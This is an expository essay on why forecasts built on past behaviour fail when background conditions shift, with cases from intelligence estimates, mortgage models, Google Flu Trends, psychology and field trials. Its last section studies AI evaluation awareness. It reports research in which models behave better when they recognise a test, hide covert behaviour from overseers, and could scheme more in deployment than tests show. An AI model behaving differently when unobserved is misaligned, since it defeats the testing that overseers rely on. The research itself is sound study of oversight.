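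Another explanation is that the forecast was sound and something unlikely happened. If the estimators meant that there was a one in ten chance of missiles, about one in ten such forecasts should fail, and a single outcome cannot show that the figure was too low. They gave no figure, so nobody can check it against their other forecasts either.

Kent rejected predicting the worst case because readers would either tire of false alarms or be frightened into a bad policy. That is a good reason not to call the missiles likely, but the estimators could still have called them unlikely and stated the assumption this depended on. Smith thinks that checking the assumption might have led them to qualify the forecast, or led Washington to tell Moscow plainly how it felt. Even a 10% chance of missiles could matter a great deal to an official deciding whether to order more reconnaissance flights.

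### Mortgage default models

Before 2007, investors and rating agencies used statistical models fitted to earlier loans to estimate how many mortgage borrowers would default. The models relied on facts that a lender could document and others could verify, such as the borrower's credit score and the ratio of the loan to the home's value. Rajan, Seru and Vig (2009), in *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, call this hard information. Soft information is anything relevant that a third party cannot verify. For example, a loan officer might learn in an interview that an applicant is likely to lose her job, or notice that an appraiser has overstated the value of the home.

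The models predicted future defaults from the past default rate of borrowers with the same hard information. That rate depended on lenders also gathering soft information and rejecting some applicants because of it. Lenders had less reason to do this as they sold more of their loans to investors, a practice called securitisation. A lender who keeps a loan loses money if the borrower defaults, so an interview can be worth its cost. An investor who buys the loan cannot verify what the lender learned in the interview and will not pay extra for it.

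In an invented example, 100 loan applicants have the same credit score. Eighty of them have a 10% chance of defaulting, and the other twenty, whom an interview would identify, have a 50% chance. A lender who interviews the applicants lends only to the eighty, and 10% of the loans default. A lender who skips the interviews lends to everyone, and 18% default (0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 50%). A model fitted to the first lender's loans predicts a 10% default rate for both lenders. Applicants in Hennessy and Goodhart's theory inflate their bank balances, but nobody in this example has altered a recorded figure.

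The journal version, *The failure of models that predict failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2015), describes more than neglect. Lenders had an incentive to approve applicants who looked good on the figures investors would see, even when other facts suggested they were poor risks.

The data cover American subprime mortgages (loans to borrowers with weak credit) that were issued between 1997 and 2006 and then sold to investors. The interest rates suggest that lenders stopped using soft information. In 1997, the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the home's value accounted for 3% of the variation in rates, but by 2006 they accounted for almost 50%. Rates also became more alike among borrowers with the same credit score, especially when that score was low.

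Rajan and colleagues then fitted a default model to loans from 1997 to 2000, when securitisation was less common, and used it to predict whether later loans would default within two years. It predicted too few defaults in every year from 2001 to 2006. It predicted that about 6% of loans issued in 2004 would default, but 13.9% did. The errors were largest for borrowers with low scores and relatively large loans, for whom soft information should matter most. From 2003 onwards, the errors were also larger for borrowers who had not fully documented their income and assets.

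To check whether a model would fail on any new year's loans, the researchers predicted defaults on poorly documented loans from 1999 and 2000 using only earlier ones. The average error was close to zero.

They also considered other reasons why borrowers with the same score might have become riskier. Cheaper funding could have made it profitable to lend to riskier people, but lenders would then have charged those people more, and rates at a given score should have spread out. Instead, they converged. Borrowers might also have raised their scores artificially before applying. Scores should then have dropped soon after the loan, mainly among borrowers with low scores, but such drops were more common among borrowers with high scores.

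### Less screening or falling house prices?

The obvious rival explanation is that house prices fell. While prices are rising, a borrower who cannot keep up the payments can often sell the house and repay the loan, but once the house is worth less than the debt, selling it no longer raises enough to do so. Rising prices were therefore a second background condition.

Falling prices explain part of the errors for 2005 and 2006, but not the error for 2004. The national index did not drop below its level of two years earlier until August 2007, after the two-year period for the 2004 loans had ended. To measure the effect of prices, Rajan and colleagues gave the model the actual change in each state's house prices over the two years after each loan, which no forecaster could have known. The table shows by how many percentage points each version of the model underpredicted defaults.

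| Year of loan | Fitted to 1997–2000 loans | Refitted each year to all earlier loans | Refitted, with later house prices known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 14.7 | 8.3 | 4.9 |
| 2006 | 25.5 | 15.1 | 6.1 |

Supplying house prices to the refitted model removed about 40% of its error for 2005 and 60% for 2006. Worse screening may explain some of the remaining error, but not necessarily all of it. State averages don't show that prices fell much further in some towns. The earlier loans also came from years when prices mostly rose, so they contained little evidence about how borrowers respond to a fall.

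Gerardi, Lehnert and colleagues, in *Making Sense of the Subprime Crisis*, give house prices a much larger role. They split the growth in foreclosures into two factors, the sensitivity of foreclosures to house prices and the change in those prices, and found that analysts had understood the first well. In 2005, a large investment bank calculated that a typical package of subprime loans would lose 17% if house prices fell by 5% over its life. In 2008, market prices implied a loss of 18.3%. But the bank had given this "meltdown" scenario only a 5% chance.

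So some forecasters had identified the condition and knew roughly what would follow if it changed. If they made a mistake, it was to think the change so improbable. As with the missiles in Cuba, a single outcome is not enough to show that a 5% probability was unreasonable, and economists disagreed at the time about whether houses were overpriced.

Gerardi and colleagues found that their own models often underestimated defaults too. They thought lending standards might have worsened in ways the data did not show, or their models might have misrepresented the effect of falling prices. They wrote that no research had yet separated these two explanations.

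Later evidence makes it harder to blame securitisation alone. *Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?* (Kiefer and Mayock, 2020) examines American mortgages from 2004 to 2016, including loans that lenders had kept. Default models could also be very inaccurate for loans made after 2008, when the private securitisation that Rajan and colleagues studied had almost disappeared. Kiefer and Mayock suggest that what happens to borrowers with the same recorded characteristics differs from one period to another. Borrowers with a given credit score may have steady employment in one decade and face a wave of layoffs in the next. Securitisation may still have weakened screening before 2007, but default models can fail without it.

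Securitisation was visibly growing, and economic theory indicated that as it grew, default models would predict too few defaults. The size of the error was harder to learn in time, because a two-year default rate can't be measured until two years after the loans are issued. The full result for 2004 loans was available only at the end of 2006, after lenders had issued the 2005 and 2006 loans, for which the errors were worse. The rating agency Standard & Poor's raised its predicted defaults on loans without documentation by about 60% in November 2007, when the crisis had already begun.

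### Google Flu Trends

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) collects weekly reports from doctors on how many of their patients have flu-like symptoms, but the results appear one to two weeks late. Google launched Flu Trends in 2008 to estimate the current figure from internet searches. According to *Social media*, a review of tools for tracking outbreaks, Google compared 50 million common searches with the CDC's past figures and built its model from the 45 that matched best. The model relied on people making these searches more often when more of them had flu.

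With so many candidate searches, some will match the flu data by chance or because they are also seasonal. Google's engineers had to remove searches about high-school basketball, which Americans play in winter. *Improving Google Flu Trends Estimates for the United States through Transformation* recounts that Flu Trends missed the first wave of the 2009 flu pandemic, which began outside the usual season. Seasonal timing was a background condition that had hardly varied in the earlier data. *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011) describes a new model that Google introduced in September 2009, using data from the start of the pandemic.

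The new model later erred in the other direction, with estimates that were too high in 100 of 108 weeks from August 2011 to September 2013. In the 2011–12 season they exceeded the actual level by more than 50%, and at one point the following winter they were more than double the CDC's figures. A simple projection from three-week-old CDC data would have been more accurate.

### Searchers or the search engine?

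The most common explanation is that the people searching had changed. Alarming news about flu in the winter of 2012–13 may have led healthy people to look it up. But the overestimates had begun more than a year earlier, and publicity about bird flu in 2005–06 and swine flu in 2009 had not led to similar errors.

The search engine had also changed. Google reported in June 2011 that it had begun to suggest additional search terms, and in February 2012 that it was listing possible diagnoses for people who searched for symptoms such as fever or a cough. A person with a cold might therefore have clicked on a suggestion about flu treatments that she would not have typed herself. This explanation fits the fact that searches for flu treatments, and for how to tell flu from a cold, closely tracked the errors in Flu Trends.

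The evidence for this second explanation is circumstantial. Google never published the 45 search terms, so outsiders cannot check whether the affected searches were among them. The two causes could also reinforce each other if a news story prompted a first search and the suggestions led to several more. Google could have separated the two causes by comparing users who saw the suggestions with similar users who did not.

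Google changed its search engine to serve users and advertisers, not to influence the flu estimates. For the forecasters, this was therefore drift rather than a case of Goodhart's law, even though their own company caused it. They could presumably have asked colleagues about the changes, but Google announced 86 in June and July 2012 alone, and it would have been hard to guess which mattered.

They could have corrected the estimates without knowing the cause, because an error in one week tended to persist into the next. *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends* (Kandula and Shaman, 2019) did this afterwards with a model that combined the latest Flu Trends estimate with recent figures from Flu Trends and the CDC. The model reduced the average squared error by 44% overall and by 80% in 2012–13. The forecasters Lucas praised had corrected their equations in much the same way. Such corrections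 work for flu because the CDC's figures arrive soon after each estimate. A mortgage forecaster has to wait two years for the outcome, and Kent's office had no series of near-identical forecasts to learn from.

### The forecasts nobody wrote up

Case reports are useful for showing how a regularity fails. Rajan and colleagues could trace how the sale of loans changed what lenders made the effort to learn about borrowers, and how that led to defaults among particular kinds of borrower. A break test on default rates alone would have shown them little more than the date when the rates changed.

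Case reports cannot show how often such failures happen, because people seldom write up forecasts that succeed. Suppose governments and firms make 10,000 important forecasts from past behaviour in a decade. If 1% fail badly, there are 100 failures to write about, and if 30% do, there are 3,000. An author could easily find three striking examples either way, so finding them is hardly evidence for one rate over the other.

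The Cuban case alone does not give us a failure rate, because it leaves out the other estimates. American intelligence produced 50 to 80 national estimates a year, and Kent claimed that formal estimates had been right in hundreds of cases. Few people have heard of those, whereas CIA's *Sherman Kent and the Board of National Estimates* describes the Cuban failure as one of the greatest blunders of its kind. Kent's claim does not give us a failure rate either. He was defending his own office, he did not say what counted as right, and some of the successes may have concerned governments that had little reason to change course. Minor failures attract as little attention as successes, so counting only famous failures could make the rate look too low.

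A forecaster's record can look different depending on the period examined. Kandula and Shaman note that the most commonly cited study of Flu Trends followed the unusual season of 2012–13. Flu Trends' average squared error across American regions was 5.8 in that season and between 0.27 and 0.55 in each of the other five they examined. In ordinary seasons, its average squared error was still about 2.5 times that of the CDC's first, incomplete figures, but its estimates were available sooner.

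Knowing that a forecast failed also leads investigators to look for an assumption that nobody checked. They will usually find one, because every forecast rests on many. If the Soviets had sent only defensive weapons, few people would have questioned the assumption that Moscow understood American anger, although the estimators would have checked it no more carefully. To find out how much unchecked assumptions matter, investigators would have to examine successful forecasts just as closely. Experimenters can avoid this problem by deciding in advance which condition to change and then recording what everyone does, including those whose behaviour stays the same.

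## Experiments with people: does behaviour carry over to new settings?

To test whether the commuter's habit depends on the fare, an experimenter can raise the fare for randomly chosen passengers and compare them with the rest. Because the choice is random, other differences between the two groups tend to even out as the groups grow, so the experimenter doesn't need a complete list of what the habit depends on. But the result describes those passengers, on that line, in that year, and may not hold for other people or places.

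### One person in several situations

Psychologists cannot assign personalities to people at random, so they observe the same people in several settings. In *Personality and Assessment* (1968), Walter Mischel reviewed decades of such observations and concluded that behaviour in one situation only weakly predicts behaviour in another. The correlation seldom exceeded 0.3, on a scale where 0 means two measures are unrelated and 1 means they move together exactly.

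Part of his evidence came from the 1920s, when Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of American schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie and steal. Many children who cheated in one test behaved honestly in another. If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.3 means that about 60% of the children who cheat more than average in one test also do so in the other, compared with 50% if the two tests were unrelated.

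Seymour Epstein replied in *The Stability of Behavior* (1979) that a single occasion is a poor measure of anyone. He had students record their feelings and actions every day for several weeks. One day usually predicted another badly, but a student's average over the odd-numbered days predicted the average over the even-numbered days well, often with a correlation above 0.8. A standard formula explains the difference. If single occasions correlate at r, averages over k occasions correlate at

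k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r).

With r = 0.2 and k = 14 this gives 0.78, because the accidents of particular days largely cancel out.

The formula assumes that every occasion measures the same tendency equally well. That is reasonable for fourteen days in one setting, but less so for fourteen different settings. Mischel and Philip Peake (1982) followed 63 students at Carleton College in Minnesota and recorded signs of conscientiousness, such as punctuality and tidiness. After averaging over many occasions, they found that the same kind of behaviour correlated at about 0.65 between one time and another, but different kinds of behaviour correlated at only about 0.13. A student's punctuality at lectures therefore predicted her later punctuality there much better than it predicted the state of her room. Epstein's result helps us forecast how many trains the commuter will take next month, when her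 days will be much like the old ones, but it is little help in forecasting how she will travel on holiday.

Mischel and Yuichi Shoda later argued that people are consistent in how they respond to particular situations. *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality* (1995) describes this consistency as a profile of "if–then" rules, such as "if another child teases him, he hits out". They relied on a study they had done with Jack Wright of 53 children at a summer camp for children with behavioural problems. Observers watched each child for an average of 167 hours over six weeks and recorded how the child reacted to events such as being teased by another child or warned by an adult. Two children equally aggressive overall could have opposite profiles, because one reacted badly to teasing and the other to warnings.

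The researchers adjusted for how aggressive children usually are in each situation, then compared each child's profile on half the occasions with their profile on the other half. For verbal aggression, the correlation averaged about 0.47, which is moderate. An overall average for each child would not show these differences between situations at all.

An if–then profile records how a child behaved under different background conditions. A forecaster can use it to predict what the child will do the next time an adult gives a warning, even if warnings become more common. It can't help predict how the child will respond to an event that never happened at the camp, such as a parent's arrival.

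### Habits that lose their surroundings

The commuter may take the 7.42 because she decides to each morning or because arriving at the station sets off a routine. Judith Ouellette and Wendy Wood compared these possibilities in *Habit and Intention in Everyday Life* (1998), which combined the results of 64 studies. They separated behaviour that people can repeat daily or weekly in the same surroundings, such as wearing a seat belt, from behaviour that people can do only rarely or irregularly, such as getting a flu vaccination.

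For the frequent behaviour, past frequency predicted future frequency with a weight of about 0.45, compared with about 0.27 for people's stated intentions. A weight of 0.45 means that, of two people with the same intention, one who scores a standard deviation higher on past behaviour will on average score 0.45 standard deviations higher on later behaviour. For the infrequent behaviour, the weights were about 0.12 for past frequency and 0.62 for intentions. A forecaster should therefore rely more on past behaviour when predicting daily routines, and more on what people say they intend to do when the behaviour is rare.

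None of this evidence came from experiments. Past journeys would also predict future ones if a cheap fare, rather than habit, kept the commuter on the train. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need cases in which the surroundings changed.

In *Changing Circumstances, Disrupting Habits* (2005), Wood, Leona Tam and Melissa Guerrero Witt studied 115 students transferring to a new university. A month before and a month after the move, the students reported how often they exercised, read newspapers and watched television, where and with whom they did so, and what they intended to do. Strong habits survived the move when the relevant surroundings stayed similar, for example when a student who used to exercise with others still did. When the surroundings changed, the habits weakened, and in some cases students began to act on their current intentions instead.

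The researchers did not randomly choose whose surroundings would change. A student determined to keep running may have looked for a room near a track, so her determination could explain both the similar surroundings and the continued running. The students also reported the frequencies themselves.

A small experiment by David Neal, Wood and colleagues, *The Pull of the Past* (2011), avoids part of this problem. The researchers randomly gave people at a campus cinema either fresh or week-old popcorn. Those who usually ate popcorn at the cinema ate about as much whether it was fresh or stale, although they disliked the stale popcorn. A different group watched music videos in a meeting room, and there people with the same habit ate much less of the stale popcorn. Being in the cinema apparently kept the habit going even when it no longer served any aim, so a forecast based only on what these people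 liked would have been wrong.

A two-day strike closed many London Underground stations in February 2014. In *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation* (2017), Shaun Larcom, Ferdinand Rauch and Tim Willems used travel-card records to compare passengers whose usual journey was blocked with passengers who could travel as before. About 5% of those who had to find another route kept to it after the strike. The closures were not randomised, but few passengers can have influenced them, so the strike served as a natural experiment. A forecast that the rerouted passengers would return to their usual routes would have been right for most of them. During the strike, the rest found a route they preferred, and their earlier travel records could not have shown that they would.

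### Failed replications and hidden conditions

When a second laboratory repeats an experiment on a group of people and doesn't find the original effect, the original researcher can always suggest that some condition was different, perhaps the participants' culture or the way they were recruited. Such a condition may exist, but if nobody has to name it, no failed replication can count against the original claim.

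Many Labs 2, a project led by Richard Klein and published in 2018, tested how much such differences usually matter. Laboratories in 36 countries and territories repeated 28 psychological experiments with 15,305 participants in 125 samples. Within each sample, participants were randomly assigned to different versions of a task. The laboratories used the same materials, which experts had reviewed beforehand.

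Fifteen of the 28 effects were again statistically significant in the original direction. The median effect fell from 0.60 standard deviations in the original studies to 0.15 in the replications. If hidden conditions were usually the cause, the effects should have been large in some samples and absent in others.

Suppose an effect of 0.60 existed in a quarter of the samples and was absent from the rest. The average would be 0.15, the same as the median that Klein and colleagues found, but the effect would vary between samples with a standard deviation of 0.26. They estimated a standard deviation above 0.2 for only one of the 28 effects, and around 0.1 for eight others. Variation was mostly confined to effects that were large on average. The effects that failed to replicate mostly failed in every sample, and results differed little between online and laboratory participants.

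Klein and colleagues could not test the effect of conditions that all their samples shared. All participants did the tasks within the same few years, so the study could not rule out that a result from the 1970s depended on attitudes that have since changed throughout the world. An original researcher who offers this explanation should name the attitude and show that it matters. Given the results of Many Labs 2, the better first guess about a failed replication is that the original effect was smaller than reported or never existed.

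### One contract, two employers

The tasks in Many Labs 2 took minutes, and an experimenter could run them in much the same way anywhere, whereas a school programme lasts for months and depends on the people who run it. In trials in western Kenya, pupils learned more when a charity paid for extra teachers on short contracts. The Kenyan government then planned to hire thousands of contract teachers nationwide.

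Tessa Bold and colleagues studied the change of employer in *Experimental Evidence on Scaling Up Education Reforms in Kenya* (2018). They randomly divided 192 government primary schools across the country into three groups of 64. Each school in the first group got a contract teacher through the charity World Vision, each school in the second got one through the Ministry of Education on the same contract terms, and the third group got no extra teachers. Test scores rose by about 0.18 standard deviations under the charity, enough to move a typical pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 57th, but did not rise under the government.

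The type of teacher hired explained little of the difference. Bold and colleagues found that hiring and pay suffered more delays under the government. The teachers' union was also campaigning against the contracts, and government teachers had reason to hope that their temporary posts would become permanent. Any who did hope for this had less reason to work hard for a renewal, even though the written terms were the same. The trial assigned employers at random, so it shows convincingly that the employer mattered, but not how much of the difference came from the delays and how much from the teachers' expectations.

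A charity had run the programme in all the earlier trials, so the employer was a background condition that had never varied. More trials with charities would have made the estimate more precise without showing that the effect depended on the employer.

### Reweighting a result

If the relevant condition did vary in a trial and somebody recorded it, a forecaster can allow for it when carrying the result to a new population. Divide people into groups by the condition, take the effect that the trial found in each group, and weight it by the group's share of the new population:

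effect in new population = sum over groups of (share of new population × effect in the trial).

This is the same kind of weighted average that gave the forecast for the commuter after a possible change of job.

Suppose that in a trial of a programme to help households save electricity, homes with electric heating cut their use by 2.5% and other homes by 1.5%.

| | Homes with electric heating | Other homes | Average saving |
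|---|---|---|---|
| Saving in each group | 2.5% | 1.5% | |
| Share at the trial sites | 12% | 88% | 1.62% |
| Share at the new sites | 36% | 64% | 1.86% |

The forecast for the new sites is 0.36 × 2.5 + 0.64 × 1.5 = 1.86%, somewhat higher than the trial result because more homes there have electric heating.

The calculation needs two assumptions besides a sound trial. Every group in the new population has to appear in the trial, which would rule out reweighting the Kenyan charity trials to predict what government employees would do. Each group must also respond the same way, on average, in both places.

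The second assumption fails if an unmeasured difference between the sites affects savings. Suppose that within each heating group, households interested in saving energy save one percentage point more than the rest. Half the households at the trial sites are interested, but only 10% of those at the new sites are. The true savings at the new sites are then 2.1% for homes with electric heating and 1.1% for others, or 1.46% overall. Adjusting for heating type, the recorded difference, therefore makes the forecast worse by raising it from 1.62% to 1.86%.

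### Energy letters at 111 sites

The American company Opower works with electricity suppliers to send households letters that compare their electricity use with their neighbours' and suggest ways to save. *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* (Allcott, 2015) analysed 111 randomised trials of these letters, covering 8.6 million households. The first ten trials reduced electricity use by about 1.7% in their first year. The next 101 reduced it by an average of 1.26%, so a forecast based on the first ten would have been too high.

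Allcott had detailed data on 508,000 households at the first ten sites, which were spread across the country. He used them to predict the average saving at the later sites, adjusting for characteristics that affected how households responded, such as heating and house size. His two methods of adjustment overestimated the saving by 0.41 and 0.66 percentage points. Errors of that size would overstate the first-year savings from a national programme by $560 million to $920 million. The predicted savings for individual sites had no correlation with the actual ones.

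The early sites were unusual in ways that affected the result. Suppliers in richer and more environmentally minded areas tended to join early, and their customers responded more to the letters. Suppliers often started with their heaviest electricity users, who had more to save, and added others later. Investor-owned suppliers mostly waited until the programme had worked elsewhere, and their customers responded less, perhaps because they took less notice of what the company sent them.

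Most of this selection between suppliers seems to have been unintentional. Opower's founders approached 50 to 100 suppliers to get their first ten, and worked with whichever agreed. Neither side knew much about where the letters would work best. Even after the fact, the suppliers' measured characteristics explained just under a third of the decline from earlier to later sites.

Allcott describes a similar risk in medicine. Two large trials of a neck artery operation admitted only hospitals and surgeons that had experience with it and low death rates. After the trials found the operation fairly effective, its use nearly doubled. But death rates were considerably higher at hospitals that had not taken part, and some patients there might have done better with drugs.

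The energy trials conflict less with Many Labs 2 than they might seem to. Estimated electricity savings from the letters ranged from 0.50% to 2.63% across the 111 sites, so a forecast that the letters would save some electricity was right at every site. With sampling error removed, the savings varied between sites by roughly a third of their average. An effect of 0.3 standard deviations that varied by 0.1 would have the same relative spread, and Klein and colleagues would have called that variation slight. Hidden conditions seldom eliminated the letters' effect, but they still mattered for predicting its size.

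The errors also did not average out as the number of trials grew, because the sites that started early differed from the later ones in the same direction. Choosing sites at random would have solved this. In Allcott's calculations, randomly chosen sites predicted the overall average better than the same number of sites taken in the order they joined. Adjusting for suppliers' characteristics became reliable only with about 25 sites or more, and random selection still did better.

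### Paying people for how they use their phones

Unlike the Opower households, who had no reason to influence the trials' results, a borrower has a reason to mislead a lender who judges her by her behaviour. At the time of the next experiment, about a quarter of Kenyan adults had a digital loan, often from a lender whose software decides whom to lend to based on how applicants use their phones. According to a 2015 news report, one fraudster used 30 SIM cards to work out a lender's rules and took $30,000 in a day.

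Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, tested whether a prediction rule can allow for such behaviour in advance. They recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi and installed an app that recorded, for example, when people called or texted, but not what they said. Regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they paid people according to predictions of their income, intelligence and other characteristics. The experiment went through several steps:

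1. In some weeks the app only recorded ordinary phone use. From this the researchers fitted an ordinary prediction rule with a common statistical method called LASSO, which keeps only the most useful measures.
2. In other weeks the app offered randomly chosen payments for a single behaviour, such as 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for every incoming call. This showed how easily people could change each behaviour.
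3. The researchers then calculated a second set of rules, choosing those that should predict best after people had responded to them. A lender in Hennessy and Goodhart's theory does the same, but simply knows what manipulation costs.
4. In the final stage, people could earn up to 1,000 shillings a week if, for example, the app guessed that they had a high income. Chance determined which rule the app used and whether participants saw its formula.

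The ordinary rule for income added 0.625 cents for each call someone made and subtracted 0.395 cents for each text sent. The researchers estimated that people can easily change how many texts they send but not how many calls they make. A typical participant who knew this rule would make about one more call and send about 11 fewer texts a week. The revised rule cut the deduction per text to 0.107 cents, so the same person would send only about three fewer. It also replaced incoming texts, which the ordinary rule had rewarded, with evening texts.

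Lowering the constant would not have been enough, because the most skilled tenth of participants found manipulation at least twice as easy as the least skilled tenth. Some of the variation in the recorded behaviour therefore came from skill at manipulation rather than from income.

The table shows the results for all the predicted characteristics together. The error is the square root of the average squared difference between what the app paid and what each person should have received given her actual income or other characteristic.

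| | Ordinary rules | Rules that allow for manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary weeks, without incentives | $3.66 | $3.74 |
| In use, formula secret | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| In use, formula disclosed | $4.64 | $4.13 |
| Expected by the researchers' model when disclosed | $7.78 | $4.02 |

In the ordinary weeks, the revised rules predicted slightly less accurately than the ordinary ones, so a forecaster who tested both on past behaviour would have picked the wrong set. Once participants saw the formulas, the revised rules were clearly more accurate. Disclosure raised the ordinary rules' error by 23%, whereas the revised rules' error after disclosure was only 9.3% above the ordinary rules' error when secret.

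Keeping the formula secret worked fairly well because participants were bad at guessing what it rewarded. About three quarters of the estimated changes in their behaviour went in the rewarded direction when they saw the formula, compared with fewer than four in ten when they knew only what the app was meant to predict. When told to look like high earners without seeing the formula, participants seem to have sent more texts and made fewer calls, which would have lowered their payments, although these two changes were too uncertain to distinguish from chance. A borrower who applies every month would have more time to learn what the formula rewards than these participants did.

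A serious weakness of the experiment is that phone use predicted income and intelligence very poorly, accounting for less than 3% of the variation in either. In ordinary weeks, paying everyone the average would have produced an error only about five cents higher than the ordinary income rule did. After disclosure, that rule may have been no better than paying everyone the average. The revised rule's advantage for income alone, $3.48 against $3.68, could also easily be due to chance. The strong evidence comes from combining all the characteristics, and it shows that allowing for manipulation limits the damage it does. A lender with better data might see larger effects, because it has more accuracy to lose.

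The researchers' model also predicted far more damage to the ordinary rules than occurred ($7.78 against $4.64). Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) explain in their online appendix that the app never paid less than 50 or more than 1,000 shillings, which may have limited the harm from extreme manipulation. The model's forecast for the revised rules was much closer, which makes sense because those rules give people less reason to change their behaviour.

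Few lenders could spend months paying customers to change their phone habits, so cheaper ways to estimate the cost of manipulation would be useful. In *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) asked 177 people, including researchers from several fields and online workers, to predict how Kenyans would respond to the payments. The costs implied by their answers were too low, but had a correlation of 0.75 with the costs estimated from the experiment.

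The researchers also asked people hypothetical questions about changing their own phone use (reported in the appendix). The answers suggested that texts were almost as hard to change as calls, but in the experiment texts were more than ten times easier to change. Even so, the researchers' model predicts that an income rule based on the survey answers would have an error of $3.64 after disclosure, compared with $3.88 for the ordinary rule and $3.59 for one based on the experimental results. Nobody has yet tested this prediction by paying people according to the survey-based rule.

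These costs are also background conditions, no matter who measures them. If a phone company made calls free, or someone sold an app that placed them automatically, both high and low earners could make more calls, and the revised rule would reward them for it.

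## Tests and deployment records of AI models

An AI language model usually starts each conversation with no memory of earlier ones, so its developers can give it the same request a thousand times and change one detail at a time. An experimenter cannot repeat a morning this closely with a human commuter, who would remember the first one. But developers most want to know how the model will behave once the public is using it.

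Developers test a new model before releasing it and infer that if it behaves well in evaluation, it will also behave well in deployment. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel*, points out that this inference relies on a "stationarity assumption" that the model acts the same way, or similarly enough, in both settings. This is the same as the stability assumption. One condition that may differ between the settings is whether the model takes the situation to be a test. Researchers call a model's ability to recognise tests evaluation awareness, which need not imply consciousness.

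Suppose one model always refuses to help with fraud, and another refuses only when the request looks like a test. If every test request looks like a test, both models will refuse in all of them, and no number of similar tests will distinguish the two models, as the bounds of Bellot and colleagues would suggest.

### Can models recognise a test?

AI models can often tell tests from real use when asked. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI study, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) showed the company's model GPT-5.2 records of its own earlier work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It identified at least 98.9% of the records from every kind of conventional test, and mistook only 5.4% of real conversations for tests. Its reasoning suggested that it recognised the tests by obvious features, such as exam-style questions or an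 instruction to save the answer in a file called "solution.py". The real conversations it got wrong mostly came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

This shows what a model can work out when somebody raises the question. While doing the task, it may not consider the question, or it may consider it without mentioning it in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a way to look for suspicions that a model does not mention. A language model processes text as long lists of numbers called activations. Anthropic trained one copy of its model Claude to describe these activations in words and another to reconstruct them from the description alone, favouring descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction.

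The descriptions showed signs of test recognition on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions, such as deleting important files, the descriptions showed these signs 16% of the time, although Claude never mentioned a test. In real conversations with users who had agreed to let Anthropic train on their data, the figure was under 1%.

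Anthropic warns that the descriptions can be wrong and sometimes include invented details. If such errors were equally common in the benchmark and in ordinary conversations, they could not explain the difference between 26% and under 1%. But benchmark problems differ from ordinary conversations in subject and style, and the method may report signs of a test in anything that resembles a programming exercise. To rule this out, Anthropic would have to compare the benchmark with real requests for the same kind of work.

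*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examines six open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. In all six, a simple classifier could use the model's activations to distinguish test prompts from deployment prompts. Given one of each, it would rate the test prompt as more test-like over 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The activations therefore contain information about whether a prompt is a test, but this result does not show that the models use that information to decide how to behave.

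### Does recognising a test change behaviour?

To find out whether a model behaves differently when it thinks it is being tested, researchers have to change how it interprets the situation without changing the task. Bronson Schoen and colleagues, from OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research, did this in 2025 while studying training meant to reduce covert behaviour, which a model hides from the people overseeing it. According to *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026), the training reduced covert behaviour in tests but also made the models more aware of their situation. Covert behaviour increased when the researchers suppressed reasoning about being tested and decreased when they introduced it. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore have come from models recognising the tests.

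Because the researchers themselves changed the reasoning, the result is good evidence that recognising a test can cause a model to behave better. It does not show how often models behave covertly in deployment, because a test with this reasoning suppressed still differs from real use in many other ways.

Other models have responded less. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which adding or removing statements about being tested had little or no effect on the answers of open-weight reasoning models. It also cites a 2025 study by Abdelnabi and Salem, who found that changing models' test awareness shifted their safety-related behaviour, but the size and direction of the shift depended on the model.

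These results need not conflict. Removing a sentence about being tested from a model's reasoning may not weaken its recognition of the test. The behaviours also differed, and being watched is more relevant to deciding whether to hide something than to answering a factual question. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Nayan and colleagues that the ability to recognise a test varies independently of the ability to act on that recognition. A high recognition rate is therefore a reason to check for a difference in behaviour, but it doesn't show how large the difference is. In at least one case, an outside evaluator declined to give an assessment because the model appeared to have recognised the test.

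### Why an average score cannot reveal the gap

Vishwarupe and colleagues define the Evaluation Differential for a given type of behaviour as

ED = P(test) − P(use),

where P(test) is the model's average score on a set of tasks in test-like contexts, and P(use) is its average score on the same tasks in contexts like ordinary use. They prove that no score averaged over both kinds of context can reveal this difference.

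Two imaginary models are enough for the proof. Suppose half the contexts resemble tests and half resemble ordinary use, and a score of 1 means the model always behaves well.

| | Score in test-like contexts | Score in contexts like ordinary use | Average | Evaluation Differential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 1 | 0 | ½ | 1 |
| Model 2 | ½ | ½ | ½ | 0 |

Both models score one half on the test, however many times the evaluator repeats it. In ordinary use, model 1 never behaves well and model 2 behaves well half the time.

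An evaluator who can create both kinds of context can avoid the problem by reporting the two scores separately. Most benchmarks don't allow this, because every item looks like a test. On such a benchmark, Model 1 would score 1 and appear safer, although it is more dangerous in use.

Averaging over tasks can also hide differences between a model's behaviour in tests and in use. If the model behaves better in tests than in use on half the tasks, and worse by the same amount on the other half, the average difference is zero even though its test results are misleading on every task.

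Vishwarupe and colleagues also give an example of a safety limit, using invented figures. A model schemes in 5% of test cases, and its developer claims it will scheme in no more than 10% of cases once deployed. If other evidence suggests that being in a test lowers the rate by 20 percentage points, the rate in deployment would be 5 + 20 = 25%, so the claim would be false even though the test result appears to support it.

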